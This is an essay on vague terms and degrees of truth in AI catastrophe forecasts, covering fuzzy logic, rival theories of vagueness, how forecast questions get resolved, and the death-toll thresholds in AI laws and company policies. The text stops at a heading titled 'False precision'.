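# Degrees of truth in forecasts of catastrophe and loss of control

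## Vague words, degrees of truth and forecasts

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence depend on words such as "catastrophe" and "loss of control", which have no sharp boundary. Some logicians and philosophers think statements containing such words can be partly true, and some forecasters similarly propose resolving questions partway between yes and no. In an invented example, a forecasting site asks, "Will AI cause a catastrophe before 2031?" In 2029 an AI system fails and 100 people die. Although two forecasters accept all the findings of the same investigation, including the death toll and the system's role, one calls the event a catastrophe and the other calls it a terrible accident but not a catastrophe.

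More investigation can't always settle whether a vague word applies. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, gives the example that counting is enough to find out whether "Mary has 11 siblings" is true, but "Mary has many siblings" can stay unclear even after the count. Braun and Sider (2007), in *Vague, So Untrue*, define an expression as vague if a speaker who knows all the relevant facts can still find it unclear whether the expression applies. "Catastrophe" is vague by that test. An event that kills 100 people is a borderline case, because the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. An event that kills ten thousand is clearly a catastrophe, and a fault that hurts nobody clearly is not.

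Ignorance of a precise cutoff can look like vagueness. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, imagines a basketball team with a fixed minimum height, perhaps 183 cm or 184 cm, that the students hoping to join don't know. The word "tall" seems to have no such cutoff. If the forecasting site's fine print specified "at least 1,000 deaths", the two forecasters would be in the students' position, and reading the fine print would settle their dispute.

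A forecast question is a question about the future that people answer with a probability. A judge later makes an official decision on how it came out, called its resolution. For a yes-or-no question the resolution is normally yes or no, which scoring systems record as 1 or 0. The judge of the invented question has to pick one, though neither the facts nor the English language favours either. The site could have avoided this by choosing a sharpening, which is one admissible way of making the vague word exact. Smith (2008) notes in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* that "heavy" is vague in a way that "weighs over 20 kilograms" is not. In the same way, "at least 1,000 deaths" is a sharpening of "catastrophe".

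Degree theorists keep the vague word and allow statements that use it to be partly true. A degree of truth is a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true) for how true a statement is, given all the facts. A membership function converts a measured quantity into the degree to which the word applies. In the invented case, the quantity is the number of deaths, D, and the function is (log10 D − 1)/3, limited to the range 0 to 1. If 100 people died, "AI caused a catastrophe" is therefore true to degree 1/3. A later section explains how one might arrive at such a function.

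### Harm, degree and confidence

The forecaster in the invented case also has credences, or degrees of belief, which are numbers from 0 to 1 that measure how confident she is in a claim. Before the event, her credences for the years to 2031 were as follows:

| Outcome | Amount of harm (deaths) | Degree to which "catastrophe" applies | Her credence in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event | 0 | 0 | 80% |
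| Smaller event | 100 | 1/3 | 12% |
| Larger event | 1,000 | 2/3 | 5% |
| Largest event | 10,000 | 1 | 3% |

The last three columns hold different quantities, and an unlabeled "33%" next to the word "catastrophe" could belong to any of them. If 300 people worked at the site of the accident and 100 died, 33% is a measure of harm. Rounded, 33% is also the degree to which 100 deaths count as a catastrophe. Someone else might have given 33% as the chance that something catastrophic happens before 2031.

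Harm, degree of truth and credence respond differently to the same change. If deaths double from 100 to 200, the harm doubles, but the degree to which "catastrophe" applies rises only from 0.33 to about 0.43. If deaths double from 10,000 to 20,000, the harm doubles again, but the degree stays at 1 because the word already applied in full. Credence depends on the evidence that an event happened or will happen. Once the investigators have confirmed the 100 deaths, the forecaster's credence in that outcome rises from 12% to nearly 100%, but the degree stays at 0.33 because the new evidence doesn't affect how well the word fits the outcome.

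The philosopher Kenton Machina (1976), in *Truth, Belief, and Vagueness*, warned against confusing degrees of truth with degrees of certainty, or with how close a false statement comes to being true. On this view, "All crows are black" is false because some crows are not black, however few the exceptions. A colour chip that is red to some degree really is somewhat red. By the same reasoning, a degree of 1/3 for the 100 deaths means that the event was a catastrophe to some extent and to some extent was not, rather than that it fell short of being one.

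### Where degrees of truth come from

Logicians developed degrees of truth before they applied them much to vague words. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz gave the first rigorous formulation of many-valued logic, according to Simons in *Łukasiewicz and the Several Senses of Possibility*, and his motives were philosophical. In 1930 he and Alfred Tarski published the system that now bears his name, in which truth values can be any number from 0 to 1. The French mathematician Émile Borel had already seen the problem with vague words in 1907, when he wrote, in a passage that Égré quotes, that questions about what counts as a heap are "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer". Borel wanted to use probability to model how speakers vary in applying the word.

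The membership function came from engineering. Zadeh (1965), in *Fuzzy Sets*, observed that many classes have no precise criteria of membership. Dogs are animals and rocks are not, but he found the status of starfish and bacteria less clear. A fuzzy set gives each object a grade of membership between 0 and 1. For the class of numbers "much greater than 1", Zadeh suggested a grade of 0.01 for the number 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. He called such an assignment precise, albeit subjective, and that description fits the death scale too. He also called the notion "completely nonstatistical", because the imprecision comes from missing criteria and need not involve a random variable. In a footnote he pointed out that reading the grades as truth values gives a many-valued logic.

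Joseph Goguen took up that suggestion in *The logic of inexact concepts* (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* credits him with the original semantics of fuzzy logic, which is truth-functional, meaning that the degree of truth of a compound statement depends only on the degrees of truth of its parts.

In 1976 Machina added an argument by elimination that some vague statements have a truth value somewhere between true and false. Suppose Horatio throws some petunia plants on top of wet soil and leaves them there. Neither "true" nor "false" seems right for the statement "Horatio planted petunias", but Machina argues that it must still have a truth value. It is hard to deny that "Horatio planted petunias" is true if and only if Horatio planted petunias. If the statement had no truth value, it would be false to call it true. By the equivalence, it would then be false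 that Horatio planted petunias, so the statement would have a truth value after all. Machina admits that an opponent can escape by reading "if and only if" more loosely, but replies that the opponent must then give up the general use of indirect proof, the method of refuting an assumption by deriving a contradiction from it.

As late as 2010, Fermüller wrote in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, a review of Smith's book, that philosophers had almost universally rejected theories of vagueness based on fuzzy logic.

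### Smith's argument from closeness

Nicholas Smith's argument starts from the nature of vagueness. One death seemingly cannot make the difference between a catastrophe and something less, which philosophers call tolerance. Applied repeatedly as a strict rule (if D deaths make a catastrophe, so do D − 1), tolerance leads to the absurd conclusion that zero deaths make a catastrophe. This is the sorites paradox, and to avoid it we must reject the strict rule. But if every statement is either true or false, then somewhere between 10 and 10,000 deaths a single extra death, say the 412th, changes "this was a catastrophe" from false to true. Smith calls this sudden change the jolt problem (Cobreros, Égré and colleagues, 2024, *Tolerance and Degrees of Truth*).

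Smith replaces tolerance with a weaker principle, closeness, which Williams (2011) states in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a review of the book. On this principle, a word is vague when, for any two things very similar in the respects relevant to the word, applying it to them gives results very similar in respect of truth. True and false are as far apart as two truth values can be, so if they were the only values, "very similar in respect of truth" could only mean "the same". Neighbours in a series from 10 deaths to 10,000 would then always share a value, and so would the whole series. But the word clearly fails to apply at 10 and clearly applies at 10,000, so there must be values between true and false.

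The invented scale meets Smith's condition. Going from 100 deaths to 101 raises the degree by about 0.0014, and the largest increase from a single extra death, from 10 to 11, is about 0.014. With a cut-off at 1,000 deaths, the degree jumps from 0 to 1 at the cut-off and stays constant on either side.

Smith says that closeness requires a significant number of truth values, but he does not claim to know how many. He chooses the full continuum from 0 to 1, and rules out three values because "no third truth status can be very close to both" truth and falsity. Cobreros and colleagues disagree. If the third value means "both true and false", then a statement with that value shares truth with a neighbour that is only true, and falsity with a neighbour that is only false. An abrupt jump would require a statement that is only true right next to one that is only false, and that never happens. They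 compare the third value to grey, a region of shades that borders on both white and black.

If they are right, the absence of jolts supports having a middle value, but finer grades such as one-third and two-thirds need a separate argument. The obvious argument is that 1,000 deaths seem a clearer catastrophe than 100, even if both are borderline, and a single middle value does not show this difference. An opponent can reply that the death count already shows it. For a forecasting site the choice is partly practical, since with only three values it would have to treat 100 and 1,000 deaths alike if both fell in the middle.

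Weatherson (2004) attacks closeness itself in *Three Objections to Smith on Vagueness*, a reply to an earlier paper in which Smith gives the same definition. Two friends have a loose arrangement to meet for lunch soon after midday. "Late" is vague here, but the friend who is waiting may become noticeably more annoyed when the clock reaches quarter past. If we assign degrees of truth to match her view, "He's late" might jump from 0.6 to 0.8 at that moment. The same could well happen with death tolls, since people may react more to the thousandth death than to the nine-hundredth. The example is awkward for Smith's definition, though it relies on degrees of truth. It also weakens his argument for degrees of truth, because someone who allows a jump of 0.2 needs a further reason to forbid a jump of 1.

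There is also an old complaint that degrees make matters worse. Mark Sainsbury objected that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*. In his view, the degree theorist replaces one artificial line between true and false with infinitely many, such as the line between what is true to degree 1/3 and what is truer than that. The invented scale has conspicuous lines at 10 deaths, where the degree leaves 0, and at 10,000, where it reaches 1. According to Williams, Smith answers that a language has many acceptable interpretations, which place these lines differently, and that no fact picks out one of them. The lines are therefore unsettled, but a word is vague because of the gradual change between them. On this answer, 1/3 is an acceptable degree for the 100 deaths but not the only one, so a site that wants a single number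 has to choose its scale.

### Two rival theories

Epistemicists keep ordinary logic and say that "catastrophe" has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. Timothy Williamson, the best-known of them, holds that the boundary depends on how a great many speakers use the word, in a way as hard to predict as long-range weather, so anyone who named the right boundary would be right by luck. An epistemicist would say that one forecaster is right about the 100 deaths and the other is wrong, and that neither can know which. The number 1/3 could then only be a credence about which side of the boundary the event falls on. Mahtani gives the natural objection that people made these words up and never stipulated a boundary, so it is unclear what could have put it at 412 deaths rather than 413. Epistemicists and Smith disagree even about what vagueness is, because, as Weatherson notes, a word with a hidden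 sharp boundary is not vague on Smith's definition.

Supervaluationists, such as Kit Fine in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, consider all the admissible ways to sharpen a vague word. A statement is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. "At least 50 deaths" and "at least 1,000 deaths" are both defensible sharpenings of "catastrophe". An event with 100 deaths meets the first threshold but not the second, so "It was a catastrophe" is neither true nor false. "Either it was a catastrophe or it was not" is still true, because it holds wherever one draws the line. In a version of the theory with degrees, which Williams recommends to readers who dislike how Smith's degrees combine, a statement is truer the more sharpenings make it true. If the admissible cut-offs are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 deaths to 10,000, a third of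 them are at or below 100, so the event with 100 deaths is again a catastrophe to degree 1/3.

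## Deciding whether an unclear outcome is a matter of degree

An outcome can be ambiguous without being partial. The judge may not know what happened, the question may have two meanings, or its author may have written bad rules, and none of these problems makes a statement partly true. Still, a judge who is allowed to resolve a question partway will be tempted to do so whenever a case is hard. *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a page of advice for people who run prediction markets, recommends roughly that. Under its advice, a market's creator can decide that something that "kinda/partially/ambiguously" happened counts as, say, 75% yes and resolve to that number.

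Four questions, asked in order, help to tell the cases apart:

1. Would more facts settle it? If so, the problem is ignorance.
2. Would choosing one reading of the words settle it? If so, the problem is ambiguity.
3. Do the written criteria contradict each other or fall silent? If so, the problem is bad drafting.
4. Would slightly more of the same harm make the statement slightly truer? If so, the outcome is a matter of degree.

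Degree comes last because nobody can say how catastrophic an event was before knowing what happened and which harms count.

### Missing facts

Suppose the AI system that runs a remote chemical plant fails, and the health ministry reports 100 deaths while the interior ministry reports 1,000. The event was a catastrophe to degree 1/3 or 2/3 on the invented scale. A judge who averages these and resolves to 1/2 has picked the degree for about 316 deaths, which neither ministry reported. The average may be a sensible forecast, but it is a poor finding about a past event. The judge should wait for a proper count. If none ever comes, the judge can resolve the question as "Ambiguous". Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, uses this resolution when the state of the world stays too uncertain, and leaves the forecasts unscored.

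An unclear outcome may have a definite answer that further investigation would reveal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* describes a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese, but can calculate his body mass index and then try a weight-for-height chart. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method would settle the matter. The same entry mentions the question of where a snake's tail begins, which sounds unanswerable but can be settled by tracing down from the rib cage. Similarly, valve logs might settle whether an AI system caused a chemical leak, even if the question first seems philosophical.

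Epistemicists think every borderline case has an unknown fact of the matter, so they would always stop at this step. For the test to be useful, "more facts" has to mean facts that somebody could find out.

### Two readings, or no rule

In another invented case, an AI trading system wipes out $40 billion of savings and kills nobody. This is clearly a catastrophe if the word includes financial ruin, as some people use it, but not if it means only great loss of life, as others do. "Half true" would be wrong under either definition, and the answer is a plain yes or no once the site's operators say which one they meant.

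A reading must be a sense the word already has. If "at least 1,000 deaths" counted as a reading of "catastrophe", choosing a reading would settle every borderline case, and we would never need to ask whether an outcome was a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the difference with the word "child", which can mean a person's offspring or only immature offspring. A speaker can say which of these she meant, but she can't make the word literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. Her listeners would take her to be adopting a special cut-off, like a threshold of 1,000 deaths for "catastrophe".

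The entry also suggests checking whether speakers hedge when they learn what makes the case unclear. Someone who says that all bachelors are men won't take it back on learning that "bachelor" can also mean a male seal. But someone who calls Martha a woman will start to hedge on learning that she is young enough to be a borderline case. Similarly, an investor who calls the trading loss a catastrophe can stand by that after hearing that other people reserve the word for deaths. A reporter who called the plant accident a catastrophe when she thought 5,000 people had died will probably hedge when the toll turns out to be 100.

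Forecasters often use "ambiguous" for badly drafted questions as well. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* applies the word to any question that doesn't make clear which states of the world would resolve it, or that allows competing interpretations. One of its examples is a question that relies on a media outlet's reporting and has no fallback if the outlet closes. Suppose the invented site had promised to follow a public register of AI accidents, and the register shut down in 2028. The judge would have no rule for an accident in 2029, and neither a better death count nor a dictionary would supply one. Metaculus has a separate resolution, "Annulled", for questions whose key assumption has failed.

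Written criteria can also conflict with the headline that forecasters read first. A commenter in *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* cites a debt market on the exchange Kalshi, in which many traders lost real money, and concludes that it is very hard to write criteria that are unambiguous and also match the headline. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two people read them carefully and reach different but reasonable interpretations, at least one is likely to get a bad score through no fault of their own. It would be better to fix the rules or cancel the question than to resolve it at a number such as 0.5, which would only spread the unfairness among forecasters.

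The original accident, with its 100 confirmed deaths, is different because the investigation is finished, everyone agrees that the question concerns deaths, and the criteria use only the word "catastrophe". One more death would make the statement very slightly truer. The comparison must be with a case involving more harm, because more evidence would change only the credence.

Metaculus has no label designed for this case, since the facts are clear and no assumption has failed. But it allows "Ambiguous" for a yes-or-no question with underspecified criteria, so a judge there could still leave every forecaster unscored. Metaculus mainly tries to keep such questions off the site. It cites "When will the United States collapse?" as a poor question and suggests asking instead for the country's score in a future edition of a named report on freedom.

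### A case that mixes the kinds

Real disputes about an outcome will often have more than one cause. Suppose the AI system that balances a region's power grid shuts down in a heatwave, and the power stays off for three days. Hospitals count 100 patients who died when their equipment stopped. Epidemiologists compare the week with a normal one and estimate 1,000 extra deaths. The grid's operator says a storm would have cut the power anyway.

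The dispute about the cause starts because people don't know what happened, and the system's logs may settle it. But suppose the logs show that the storm alone would have cut the power for one day, and that a faulty restart by the AI added the other two. Everyone would then know what happened, but it would still be unclear whether AI "caused" the deaths. If the restart had added six days, the claim would seem truer. So part of the remaining unclarity is a matter of degree, but it is about how far AI caused the deaths, which the death scale doesn't measure.

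The dispute about the toll is mostly ambiguity. The hospitals counted people whose equipment failed, and the epidemiologists estimated how many more people died than usual, so both figures could be right. The judge has to decide which deaths the question was about. If the criteria should have specified this and didn't, the question was also badly drafted. The estimate of 1,000 also has a margin of error, which is ignorance again. After separating out these problems, the judge can use the scale, which gives 1/3 for the hospitals' figure and 2/3 for the epidemiologists'. A judge who skipped these steps and resolved the question to 50% might arrive near a defensible number, but could not explain to the forecasters where it came from.

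### The argument over Ngo's post

In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024) put several of these kinds of unclarity on one scale. Commenters on the forum LessWrong then argued at length, partly about whether they belong there. Ngo describes Bayesians as treating each claim as either true or false and assigning it a credence. He wanted truth values between true and false, and gave four reasons for them.

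His first ground was vagueness, because a thing can fit the word "large" more or less well. The second was approximation, since "there's a grocery store 500 meters away" may be roughly true but strictly false. The third was context. In an example he borrowed from the writer David Chapman, someone asks whether there is water in the refrigerator and is told that there is, in the cells of the eggplant. The last was nonsense. "There's a tiger in my house" is false, so its negation is true, but "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is still nonsense when negated.

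Ngo conceded that a single scale from 0 to 1 might oversimplify these four things, that fuzzy logic lacks most of the appealing properties of classical logic, and that nobody can yet say what makes a claim X% true rather than Y% true.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, replied that fuzzy truth values were "a step in the wrong direction". In his view, "large" has several readings, and people pick one from the context. Giving the sentence a single fractional truth value leaves out how they pick, which is the interesting part. He made a similar point about the refrigerator, where measuring how much a sentence depends on context doesn't show which context applies. For the grocery store, the question is how many metres off the 500-metre figure might be, rather than how true it is.

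He seems right about the store and the refrigerator. He is only partly right about "large", because fixing the context does not remove the borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of "tall", which becomes much clearer when it means tall for an eighteenth-century French man, although some such men are still borderline. A commenter called cubefox gave Wentworth much the same answer.

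Ngo replied with an example closer to catastrophe, in which a friend says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. The hypothetical friend doesn't specify whether humanity would count as extinct if people had genetically engineered themselves into another species, uploaded their minds to computers, or had themselves frozen for later revival. Ngo argued that if the friend never considered these possibilities, no fact settles whether the claim included them. Wentworth answered that a Bayesian can stay uncertain about a sentence's meaning even after learning every physical fact, which treats the remaining vagueness as a kind of credence. A later section discusses this answer.

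The extinction example shows that a word's meaning can fail to settle a case, but it is weak support for degrees of truth. Uploaded people are not slightly more extinct than frozen ones in the way that 101 deaths are slightly more than 100. If a forecasting site had asked about extinction and the only survivors were uploads, its criteria would not have covered the case. Genetic engineering is closer to a matter of degree, since a population can gradually become less like present-day humans.

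Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, defended fuzzy logic as a step in the right direction without calling it exactly correct. In his example, nobody knows how little hair makes a person bald, but if you call Jeff bald, you may have to call Sid bald too. Demski reads fuzzy values as this kind of ranking. The threshold for applying a word changes with the setting, but the ranking stays the same. "Catastrophe" works this way. An insurer and a defence ministry may draw the line at very different death tolls, but anyone who counts 100 deaths as a catastrophe has to count 1,000 as one too, other things being equal.

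His second argument used sentences that refer to their own truth. If "this sentence is false" has truth value v, then v must equal 1 − v, which works for 1/2 but not for 0 or 1. Adding only 1/2 isn't enough, because "this sentence is either false or 1/2" has no consistent value among 0, 1/2 and 1. A consistent value always exists if truth values can be any number from 0 to 1 and all the operations are continuous. Wentworth agreed that self-reference needs something like fuzzy values. But a question about deaths doesn't refer to its own truth, so this argument gives a judge no reason to resolve it as partly true.

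Other commenters were more practical. localdeity wanted people to replace the vague word with more precise ones, at least until the remaining vagueness no longer affects any important decision. That is good advice for whoever drafts the question, but it doesn't help the judge in 2029, because the forecasters have already committed themselves and the question's author may never have thought about an event with 100 deaths. The forecaster Nuño Sempere argued that a vague outcome like extinction is much easier to forecast than to define precisely.

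### What survives for "catastrophic"

Vagueness is the only one of the four grounds that gives a good reason to call an event partly a catastrophe. Approximation doesn't, because the right response to an inaccurate figure is to correct it. If 970 people died and a newspaper printed 1,000, the correction moves the degree on the invented scale from 0.667 to 0.662. Treating closeness as truth can also lead to false conclusions, as Ngo's own example shows. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, and it is exactly true that all points on a sphere's surface are equally far from its centre, but together these imply, falsely, that the Earth has no mountains.

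Context matters a great deal in deciding what counts as "catastrophic", but mainly before grading starts. The loss of 100 people may be a catastrophe for a town of 2,000 and is much less clearly one for a country of 100 million, so the site has to specify which population it means. If it chooses the country, some death tolls will still be unclear cases, and degrees of truth are meant for those.

A meaningless statement has no degree of truth, not even 0. Under the usual rule for "not", if a statement is true to degree 1/3, its denial is true to degree 2/3. If a meaningless statement had degree 0, the same rule would make its denial completely true, but the denial is meaningless too. A judge who can find no meaning in a question should therefore annul it.

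"Catastrophe" remains vague because the harm can grow in small steps while everything else stays fixed, and the word fits slightly better at each step. But an objection similar to Wentworth's remark about metres applies here, since harm can already be counted in deaths and a forecast could use that number instead of the word. Raymond Douglas, another commenter, thought that the trouble with true-or-false beliefs doesn't arise when they are about expected observations, and a death count is an observation. This is a strong objection for someone writing a new question, and it is often right to ask for the number. The objection is weaker when the word is already in the question, or in a law or a company's safety policy that somebody has to apply, because a judge who knows that 100 people died must still decide how well "catastrophe" fits.

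The replies did not change Ngo's view much. He later wrote that he should not have opened with fuzzy truth values, since his main point was that people should reason with whole models of the world, which can be closer to or further from the truth. He also said that most formal accounts of fuzzy truth seemed pretty useless to him. He had earlier admitted that nobody knows what makes a claim X% true rather than Y% true, and this problem applies to the death scale as well. Demski regards the exact numbers as only a way of modelling the ranking, and death tolls would rank the same if 100 deaths had degree 1/2 instead of 1/3.

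## Setting a scale for "catastrophic"

Ranking death tolls doesn't determine how catastrophic each one is, so the question writer has to assign the degrees and publish them before anyone forecasts. That means deciding which harms to count, where "catastrophic" clearly doesn't apply and where it clearly does, what curve connects those two points, and how to combine different kinds of harm. The invented site counts only deaths, on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 10,000, but another site could reasonably make a different choice at every step.

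### What to count

A scale based on deaths still needs rules about whom to count. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents, and the largest of them to publish safety plans. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" counts the dead and the seriously injured together, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws. Suppose the invented accident killed 100 people and seriously injured 900. A site that copied California's rule would put 1,000 on its scale and get 2/3, instead of the 1/3 it would get by counting only deaths.

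The site also needs a rule for which deaths belong to one event. California's definition covers harm "arising from a single incident". An earlier draft, analysed in *SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), also covered a "scheme, or course of conduct". Suppose an AI system gives bad advice about drug doses and kills 20 people in each of ten hospitals. If each hospital counts as a separate event, each event is a catastrophe to degree 0.10, but if all 200 deaths count as one event, that event is a catastrophe to degree 0.43. Somebody also has to set a date after which deaths, for instance from contaminated water, no longer count.

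Reversibility helps grade only some harms. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, lists five criteria for the capabilities the company tracks most closely. One is that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning people feel it at once or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it. Every death is irreversible, so reversibility adds nothing to a death count. It could matter a great deal for a damaged power grid, or for loss of control over an AI system, which has a separate scale in the next section.

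We can test whether another kind of harm belongs on the scale by holding deaths fixed and varying that harm. If 100 people die in a power cut, for example, "catastrophe" may fit better when the power stays off for three months than when it stays off for three days. If so, a scale that counts only deaths leaves out part of the word's meaning. The invented site still counts only deaths, because a judge can check that number.

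### Fixed points in laws and company policies

The two fixed points should lie where speakers agree. *Natural categories* (1978) describes an experiment in which thirty college students decided, in two separate sessions, whether each of 540 things belonged to a given category. They agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. They disagreed with each other about in-between items such as bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions. A site could run the same test with death tolls and move its fixed points apart until people mostly agree about both. An easier approach is to look at the figures that legislators, companies and forecasters have already chosen.

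| Text | People | Money | Degree of the "people" figure on the invented scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, original version | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | at least $1 billion | 0.33 |
| California's SB 53, draft of July 2025 | more than 100 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | 0.33 |
| SB 53 as enacted and RAISE Act as amended | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | 0.23 |
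| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars | 0.77 or more, if "thousands" starts at 2,000 |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 10% of humanity, about 800 million killed | none | 1 |

The original version of the RAISE Act, New York's counterpart to SB 53, used the term "critical harm", according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses "catastrophic risk", with almost the same definition as California's law. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 exercise in which forecasters and specialists estimated threats to humanity, counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

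The highest of these figures is 16 million times the lowest. Small differences in wording can also matter. If the invented accident killed exactly 100 people and seriously injured nobody, its toll would meet New York's original figure of "100 or more" but not the "more than 100" in California's July draft. It would exceed the current figure in both states.

Neither law would cover the accident on the basis of its toll alone, so a site that borrows the figure of 50 is using only part of the definition. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it. A control system that malfunctions at a chemical plant might meet none of these conditions, however many people die.

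OpenAI uses two sets of figures. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, gives a figure of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property losses, and notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The fatality figure is also narrower than California's, which includes serious injuries. An incident with 40 deaths and 30 serious injuries would pass California's threshold but not OpenAI's, although OpenAI presents its figure as one example of what its definition covers.

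The same document serves as OpenAI's public summary under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code gives no death toll that could be used to set a scale. It is about "systemic risk", which the EU's AI Act describes in terms of large effects on such things as public health, safety and fundamental rights. OpenAI's list of systemic risks includes election interference, but an AI campaign that overturned an election without killing anyone would score 0 on the invented scale.

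These figures are weak evidence about what "catastrophe" means, because they were set for other purposes. A legislature, for example, may choose a low threshold as a precaution. Still, two states were willing to class 51 casualties as "catastrophic", so the word probably applies to some extent at that level, which suggests a lower fixed point of 50 or less. OpenAI says it deliberately set a high bar, so its "thousands" gives some support to an upper point in the thousands. The tournament's 800 million doesn't help set the upper point, because almost everyone would call 700 million deaths a catastrophe. The invented scale, from 10 to 10,000, is one of many that fit this evidence.

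A law needs a threshold for "catastrophic" because it imposes duties. Developers must report certain incidents, including harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The duty to report either applies or doesn't, and a company's staff have to find out quickly which. In New York, a large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. The penalty depends on how severe the violation is, so the law does use degrees once it is settled that there was a duty. A forecasting site only has to give scores, which can be fractions.

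The threshold doesn't make the law precise, either. Both states require a catastrophic risk to be "foreseeable and material", and they count "serious" injuries. Lawyers could agree that 51 people were hurt and still disagree about whether all 51 injuries were serious.

### The curve between the points

The simplest curve is a straight line in the number of deaths. Between 10 and 10,000 deaths, it gives 100 deaths a degree of 0.01 and 1,000 deaths a degree of 0.10, so an accident that killed 1,000 people would hardly be a catastrophe. The logarithmic scale gives 0.33 and 0.67, which seems closer to how people talk. That impression is a weak reason to choose it, though, and there are at least two better ways to choose a curve.

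One way to set a scale is to ask people what the word means to them. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, worked out membership functions for words such as "doubtful", "probable" and "likely". They displayed probabilities as coloured areas on spinners, so nobody had to use numbers. In one task, people saw a word and two spinners, and judged which spinner the word described better and by how much. The researchers calculated each person's membership function from these answers. In a second task, the same people saw one spinner and two words, and judged which word fitted better. The functions from the first task predicted the answers in the second fairly well, which suggests they captured something about what the words meant to each person. Each person was consistent, but people differed a lot from one another.

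We can apply the method to death tolls. Suppose a respondent compares pairs of tolls from 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 deaths, and moves a pointer towards the one that "catastrophe" describes better. Moving it all the way counts as 1 and no preference counts as 0. She moves it 0.2 towards 100 when comparing 100 with 10, 0.5 towards 1,000 when comparing 1,000 with 100, and 0.2 towards 10,000 when comparing 10,000 with 1,000. Her answers for the wider gaps are the sums of these. We score each toll by averaging its results against all four tolls, counting the comparison with itself as 0 and a result as negative if the pointer moved towards the other toll. The averages are −0.45, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.45. Rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 gives degrees of truth of 0, 0.22, 0.78 and 1. This respondent's curve is steeper in the middle than the invented scale.

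The stretching shows a limit of the method. Her comparisons fix the relative spacing of the death tolls, but they don't show that 10 deaths are not a catastrophe at all or that 10,000 fully count as one. The site has to set those two points some other way.

The way a question is asked also affects the answers. Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, had 20 graduate students judge probability phrases both by comparing pairs of spinners and by directly rating how well a phrase described a single spinner. The two methods gave curves of similar shape and were about equally stable between sessions. But the direct ratings were higher more or less throughout the curve in 52 of 100 cases, and lower in only about a dozen. The paired comparisons also agreed slightly better with the order in which the students ranked the spinners.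 If the result holds for a word so unlike "probable", answers to a direct question on a site, such as "How well does 'catastrophe' describe 100 deaths?", will therefore tend to be somewhat inflated.

The site might want to average several people's curves. Rapoport and colleagues call that meaningless, because grades of membership are subjective. The site could still defend an average as a fair compromise between its users, as long as it doesn't present it as a measurement of what "catastrophe" means.

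Publishing a scale doesn't ensure that forecasters will think in its terms. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes a test with American weather forecasters, who may use "chance" in rain forecasts only for probabilities of 30%, 40% or 50%. In medical examples, the same forecasters took the word to mean, on average, 39% for a twisted ankle being sprained and 18% for a flu shot having life-threatening effects. Wallsten and Budescu conclude that "meanings cannot be legislated". The site should therefore print the degrees for several death tolls next to the question, where forecasters will see them.

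The sociologist Charles Ragin bases the curve on knowledge of the subject instead of a survey. His method, designed for comparing countries and other cases in social science, needs three anchors: full non-membership in a set, full membership, and a crossover point where a case is as much in the set as out of it. For "developed country", he set full non-membership at a national income of $2,500 per head, the crossover point at $5,000 and full membership at $20,000. He insists that researchers justify the anchors from outside knowledge and don't just take the average of their data.

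The calculation uses log odds, a way of writing numbers between 0 and 1 so that they have no upper or lower limit. The lower anchor gets log odds of −3, the crossover 0 and the upper anchor 3. A case's log odds are proportional to its distance from the crossover, with a separate rate on each side. A case with log odds x has degree eˣ/(1 + eˣ), which is about 0.05 at the lower anchor, 0.5 at the crossover and 0.95 at the upper anchor.

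For the invented case, we can keep 10 and 10,000 as the outer anchors and put the crossover halfway between them on the logarithmic scale, at 316 deaths. An event with 100 deaths then has log odds of −1 and degree 0.27, and one with 1,000 deaths has degree 0.73. If the site instead used the American legal figure of 50 as its crossover, the degrees would be 0.60 and 0.85. That one choice would change the accident with 100 deaths from mostly not a catastrophe to mostly a catastrophe, and there is little of the outside knowledge that Ragin asks for to guide it. The degrees also depend on whether the site takes logarithms of the deaths first. If it doesn't, 100 deaths have degree 0.11 even with the crossover at 316.

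### False precision

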